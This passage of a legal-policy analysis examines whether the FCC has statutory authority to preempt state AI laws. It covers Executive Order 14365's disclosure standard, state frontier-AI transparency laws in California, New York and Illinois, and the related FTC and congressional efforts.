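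*Lange* also predates the three broadband decisions and doesn't answer their central objection, that an agency without power to regulate can't preempt state law by choosing not to regulate. The Supreme Court declined to hear Minnesota's appeal in October 2019 (Next TV, *Supremes Deny Appeal of Charter VoIP Decision*). Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the denial but doubted that a policy of nonregulation counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause. In *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* (Federalist Society, 2020), Spiwak saw the October 2019 court opinions as a serious setback for preemption by nonregulation.

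*Lange* therefore gives AI companies a respectable argument in seven states. It is less useful to Carr, because it doesn't explain how the FCC could issue an order on AI that other appeals courts would uphold.

### What the FCC gave up in 2018

Ajit Pai's 2018 order, meant to free broadband from regulation, left the FCC unable to stop the states from regulating it. Feld calls this outcome of the broadband cases his favorite irony and says he had warned the FCC about it since 2010. Spiwak, who favors deregulation, calls it an unforeseen legal consequence.

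Under Title II, the part of the Act on common carriers, the FCC may "forbear", or decide not to apply a particular requirement. The Act then prohibits states from applying that requirement too. Title I, which covers information services, has no such provision, as the Second Circuit pointed out. Pai could instead have kept broadband under Title II, dropped the rules he disliked and bound the states to much of that decision.

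The irony explains the broadband cases better than it explains Carr's problem. The FCC had no power over AI to surrender in 2018. Forbearance would have blocked state versions of common-carrier duties, such as price controls, but not state laws on how companies test AI models. Since *Ohio Telecom*, Carr also can't count on undoing the 2018 mistake by reclassifying broadband.

### Sections 201(b), 303 and 1302

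Section 201(b) of the Communications Act prohibits unjust and unreasonable practices by common carriers and lets the FCC write rules to carry out the Act. AI developers are not common carriers when they sell access to a model. The rulemaking clause doesn't give the FCC power over AI by itself either, because the rules must carry out some provision of the Act that covers AI.

Section 303 gives the FCC broad powers over radio, including the power to license stations and prevent interference. A state law on software that selects radio frequencies might well intrude on those powers, but a law on AI in lending seems unlikely to. The section also contains a general rulemaking clause, but the FCC relied on that clause, among others, without success in the video description case.

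Section 1302, which Congress enacted in 1996 as section 706 of the Telecommunications Act, looks more promising at first. It requires the FCC to encourage "advanced telecommunications capability", which in practice means broadband, and to remove "barriers to infrastructure investment" if deployment is too slow. A company could argue that a state AI law is such a barrier, much as INCOMPAS did under section 253.

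The FCC said under Obama that section 1302 grants it power, said in 2018 that it doesn't, and reversed itself again in 2024. The Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules without settling the question. Feld believes the 2018 reading is back in force, while Spiwak calls the present position "murky". Spiwak is probably more accurate, but the answer hardly matters for AI. The section never mentions preemption. When the FCC used it in 2015 to override state limits on city-owned broadband, the Sixth Circuit overturned the order because Congress had made no clear statement authorizing it. That case involved a state's control over its own cities, which courts are especially careful to protect, so it doesn't decide the question for AI. But even a court that read the section broadly would have to connect the rules for an AI model to the speed at which companies build broadband networks. It would also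 have to explain why Congress, if it meant section 1302 to override state law, gave state commissions the same task of encouraging deployment.

### Is AI an information service at all?

Feld also claims that AI is no longer an information service because it reaches its users over broadband. He accepts that the same would be true of every other internet application.

The claim seems to confuse telecommunications, which is transmission, with a telecommunications service, which is the sale of that transmission to the public. An information service needs only the transmission. In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court observed that every information service provider uses telecommunications to reach its customers, and the Eighth Circuit quoted this in *Lange*.

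The case against Carr doesn't need the claim that AI isn't an information service, since AI isn't a telecommunications service either way. Feld also uses the claim to deny the FCC ancillary authority, but that authority depends on communication by wire or radio and on a duty assigned to the FCC, not on whether AI is an information service. The claim would help Feld only against *Lange*, since a policy of leaving information services alone can't protect a product that isn't one. The broadband decisions are a much safer answer to *Lange* than a definition of information service that would exclude the whole internet.

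### How much weight the FCC's view would carry

If the FCC did adopt one of these theories, a court would give its reading less weight than it might have before *Loper Bright* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. Under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit could accept in 2014 that Section 1302 grants regulatory power and later, in *Mozilla*, find it reasonable for the FCC to say that it doesn't. A court today would have to decide for itself which reading is correct.

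Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, especially if the agency has held the same view since Congress passed the law. The FCC could hardly claim that here, since it was still asking the public for a legal theory in September 2025. The agency might have lost even under the old rule of *Chevron* deference. In the broadcast flag and video description cases, both from that era, the D.C. Circuit refused to defer because Congress had not delegated the power to the FCC.

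*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) also weakens the FCC's position. A medical practice had sued over unwanted faxes, and the lower courts had treated an FCC ruling on online fax services as binding. They relied on the Hobbs Act, which requires direct challenges to FCC orders to be filed in the appeals courts, generally within 60 days. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a district court hearing an enforcement suit must interpret the law for itself, with appropriate respect for the agency's view.

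Suppose the FCC declared a state's AI law preempted and nobody challenged the order in time. If the state later sued a developer in federal district court for breaking that law, the developer would cite the order in its defense. After *McLaughlin*, the judge could probably still decide that the FCC had misread the Communications Act and let the suit go ahead.

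## The executive order's disclosure standard and what became of it

In two inquiries in September 2025, the FCC asked whether state AI laws get in the way of communications networks. On 11 December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025). Section 6 directs the FCC chair to open a proceeding to consider a nationwide "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The chair must consult the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, then the venture capitalist David Sacks, and must open the proceeding within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of state AI laws it considers "onerous".

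### What section 6 leaves open

The one-sentence instruction doesn't define an AI model or specify which developers would have to report, what they would disclose, or whether the reports would go to the public or only to the FCC. A "proceeding" could be a notice of inquiry or a notice of proposed rulemaking. Because the chair only has to determine "whether" to adopt a standard, the FCC could fully comply by taking comments and concluding that it has no power to act.

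The order also gives no legal basis for the standard in section 6, though it cites laws in other sections. Section 4, on the Commerce Department's list, cites a statute on the department's powers. Section 5 ties broadband grants to state AI laws and cites the grant statute, and section 7 cites the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Trump didn't explain the omission, but the drafters probably had no good statute to cite.

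In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) knew of no law that would let the FCC impose such a standard. The nearest precedent came from the Biden administration, when a Commerce Department bureau tried to make developers of the most advanced models file reports, relying on a power to gather information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That attempt was controversial, and Bullock could identify no comparable power for the FCC. Perhaps the drafters left the FCC to find its own authority since Carr's lawyers were already looking, in which case the order set a deadline for their search without adding any new legal basis.

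An executive order can't give the FCC the power it lacks, because only Congress can put a new industry under an agency's control. A court reviewing an FCC standard would ask which statute authorized it, and section 6 of the executive order would not be enough. Section 9 effectively includes this limit by requiring agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

The executive order doesn't purport to eliminate any state laws. As Bullock explains, it tells federal officials to take steps that might lead to preemption later, so the harder question is whether those officials have the power. Some early criticism missed this and focused on the president's own power. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, correctly wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws",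 as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

EPIC (2026) reports that on 18 December it joined the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Free Press in telling the FCC that Congress had given the agency no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules. EPIC filed similar comments on its own in January. Both filings answered the section 253 inquiries, but the jurisdictional objection is more damaging to the disclosure standard.

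### A rule for AI developers

Under the section 253 theory, the FCC would strike down a state rule without replacing it, so it wouldn't need general power over AI companies. INCOMPAS relied on this difference when it defended the wireline inquiry as "targeted in that it does not regulate AI models writ large" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast).

The disclosure standard would regulate AI models in general. The FCC would have to order companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to report on their models and have some way to punish any that refused. Only a valid federal requirement of this kind could override a state's.

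If the FCC adopted a standard and California then sued a developer for failing to report a safety incident, the developer would argue that the federal standard had replaced California's. The state would answer that the FCC had no power to make developers report anything, so its standard was void and couldn't preempt state law. If the judge agreed, the case would end without anyone comparing the federal and state duties.

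Even if the FCC overcame that objection, it would still have to show that state law conflicts with its standard. A developer can usually obey two disclosure laws by filing two reports, so the FCC would have to establish its standard as a maximum by showing that extra state reporting defeats a federal purpose. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument for broadband disclosures in *ACA Connects*, even though the FCC has long dealt with broadband providers.

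The order's First Amendment argument could also be used against its own disclosure standard. Section 4 tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which also binds the FCC. If federal lawyers persuaded a court that California can't make a developer publish its safety plans, they would find it harder to defend an FCC rule requiring something similar. The FCC could avoid this problem by requiring very little disclosure, but overriding state laws with so weak a standard would be close to preempting them by declining to regulate, which most appeals courts have rejected.

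### The state laws it would have to displace

The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Bullock and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the administration to look at disclosure laws too, in particular California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name. Bullock had considered it "virtually certain" that the administration would target the law, but called it "merely probable" after the final version dropped the reference.

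Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), certain developers of the largest models must publish how they govern and reduce risk, disclose more about how they define and assess catastrophic risks, and report certain safety incidents. Bullock considers this a light burden because every frontier developer already publishes such safety protocols.

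New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Polk (2026) explains that developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on risk management and report safety incidents, and that the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department could therefore add duties without another vote in the legislature, and an FCC standard would have to cover rules that don't exist yet.

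Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. They have 72 hours to report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) notes.

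Illinois went further than California and New York on audits. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says neither of the other states has a counterpart to this duty. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audits, start a year later.

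These laws are less of a patchwork than the order's warning about "50 discordant" standards suggests. Illinois closely followed California's and New York's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it also barred its own cities and counties from regulating AI. But California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A company could meet the shorter deadline everywhere, but it would still have to send reports to different offices and watch for changes that make the states' definitions diverge. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally friendly to business, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". The case for one federal standard is strongest for audits, which only Illinois requires.

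### Waiting for the Commerce list

The day after the signing, Carr posted on X that the FCC would open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). On 17 December he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, where Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether Congress or the president and his agencies had the power to preempt state AI laws. "We're going to initiate a proceeding," Carr said. "We're open-minded on where that goes."

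FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025) does not quote Carr citing any statute. He had also promised an open mind in July. Five months later he had a presidential instruction but, at least in public, no better legal theory. He also suggested at the hearing that the FCC is not an independent agency, which makes him unlikely to refuse the instruction outright.

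Klobuchar then turned to Gomez, who said the FCC had "very dubious authority" because, without a comprehensive federal framework, "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt". Taken literally, this is backward, since there are plenty of state laws to preempt but the FCC lacks a federal law to preempt them with. Her other reason, the gap in the Communications Act she had pointed to in July, was sounder.

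Carr's 90 days start when the Commerce Department publishes its list, which was due by 11 March 2026. If it had published on that day, Carr would have had until 9 June. FedScoop incorrectly reported that the 90 days ran from the date of the order.

The department missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on 24 April that the list had not appeared. A notice tying broadband grants to state AI laws and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were also overdue. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months, while spokespeople for Commerce and the FCC didn't respond. Some online reference pages date the list to 11 March, but they appear to have mistaken the deadline for the publication date.

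As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a published Commerce list or an FCC proceeding on the standard. The evidence that neither exists is indirect but fairly good. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication that follows the FCC closely, reviewed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. It named the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed FTC statement, but didn't mention a list or a proceeding.

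The broadband grants provide similar evidence. Under section 5, states with laws on the list were to lose their share of "non-deployment" funds, the grant money left for purposes other than building networks. Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, reported that on 4 September NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs the program, said further guidance on those funds wasn't coming right away. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported that senators of both parties were still pressing for it at the end of the month. This evidence is weaker because the guidance may be late for reasons unrelated to AI.

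If the list is still unpublished, Carr has missed no deadline, because his 90 days haven't begun. But he doesn't need to wait for the list. The order sets only a latest date for opening a proceeding, and the FCC had asked about state AI laws in September 2025 without any list. Carr may have waited because he wanted to follow the order's sequence, or because he had no legal theory he wanted to put before a court.

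### Where the effort moved

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, as section 8 of the order required. Axios described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework has no legal force, but only Congress can preempt state AI laws without first finding the authority in an old statute.

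The FTC followed on 1 July with a 2–0 vote to seek comment on a draft policy statement. Under the draft's theory, a state law can conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices if it makes a developer alter truthful outputs. Developers who changed outputs to satisfy a state without clearly disclosing the change could face legal trouble, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

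The FTC has an advantage over the FCC because the ban on deceptive practices already applies to AI companies, but the agency has trouble finding a conflict between that ban and state AI laws. Bullock had pointed out in December that a developer can alter an output without deceiving anyone if it tells users enough about the change, and that a policy statement generally can't preempt state law by itself. The draft's main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

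EPIC told the FTC that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That claim is too broad if it includes binding rules, which can displace state law when Congress has authorized them, but it is a fair objection to a policy statement. The FTC's theory also can't replace the FCC's standard, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which they can do without changing a model's answers.

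The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Obernolte and Trahan, is the bill closest to section 6. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Unlike section 6, the bill expressly protects several kinds of state law, including generally applicable law and protections for minors.

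Trahan has since moved away from a uniform national rule, and on 19 November published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one did. Democrats will control the House from January, so this version matters more than it would have in the summer. Illinois could probably keep its audits under a floor unless the federal law required something stronger. It would be harder to judge which law protected people more if, for example, the state law set a shorter reporting deadline but the federal law covered more kinds of incident.

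At a conference on 1 December, Butler said that Congress should match the strongest protections that states have adopted. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Butler would leave direct clashes between state and federal requirements to ordinary conflict preemption. EPIC therefore objects to preemption without a statute and to a weak statute, not to federal law itself. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wanted a consistent standard across all 50 states. A federal minimum wouldn't guarantee that, because any state could still require more.
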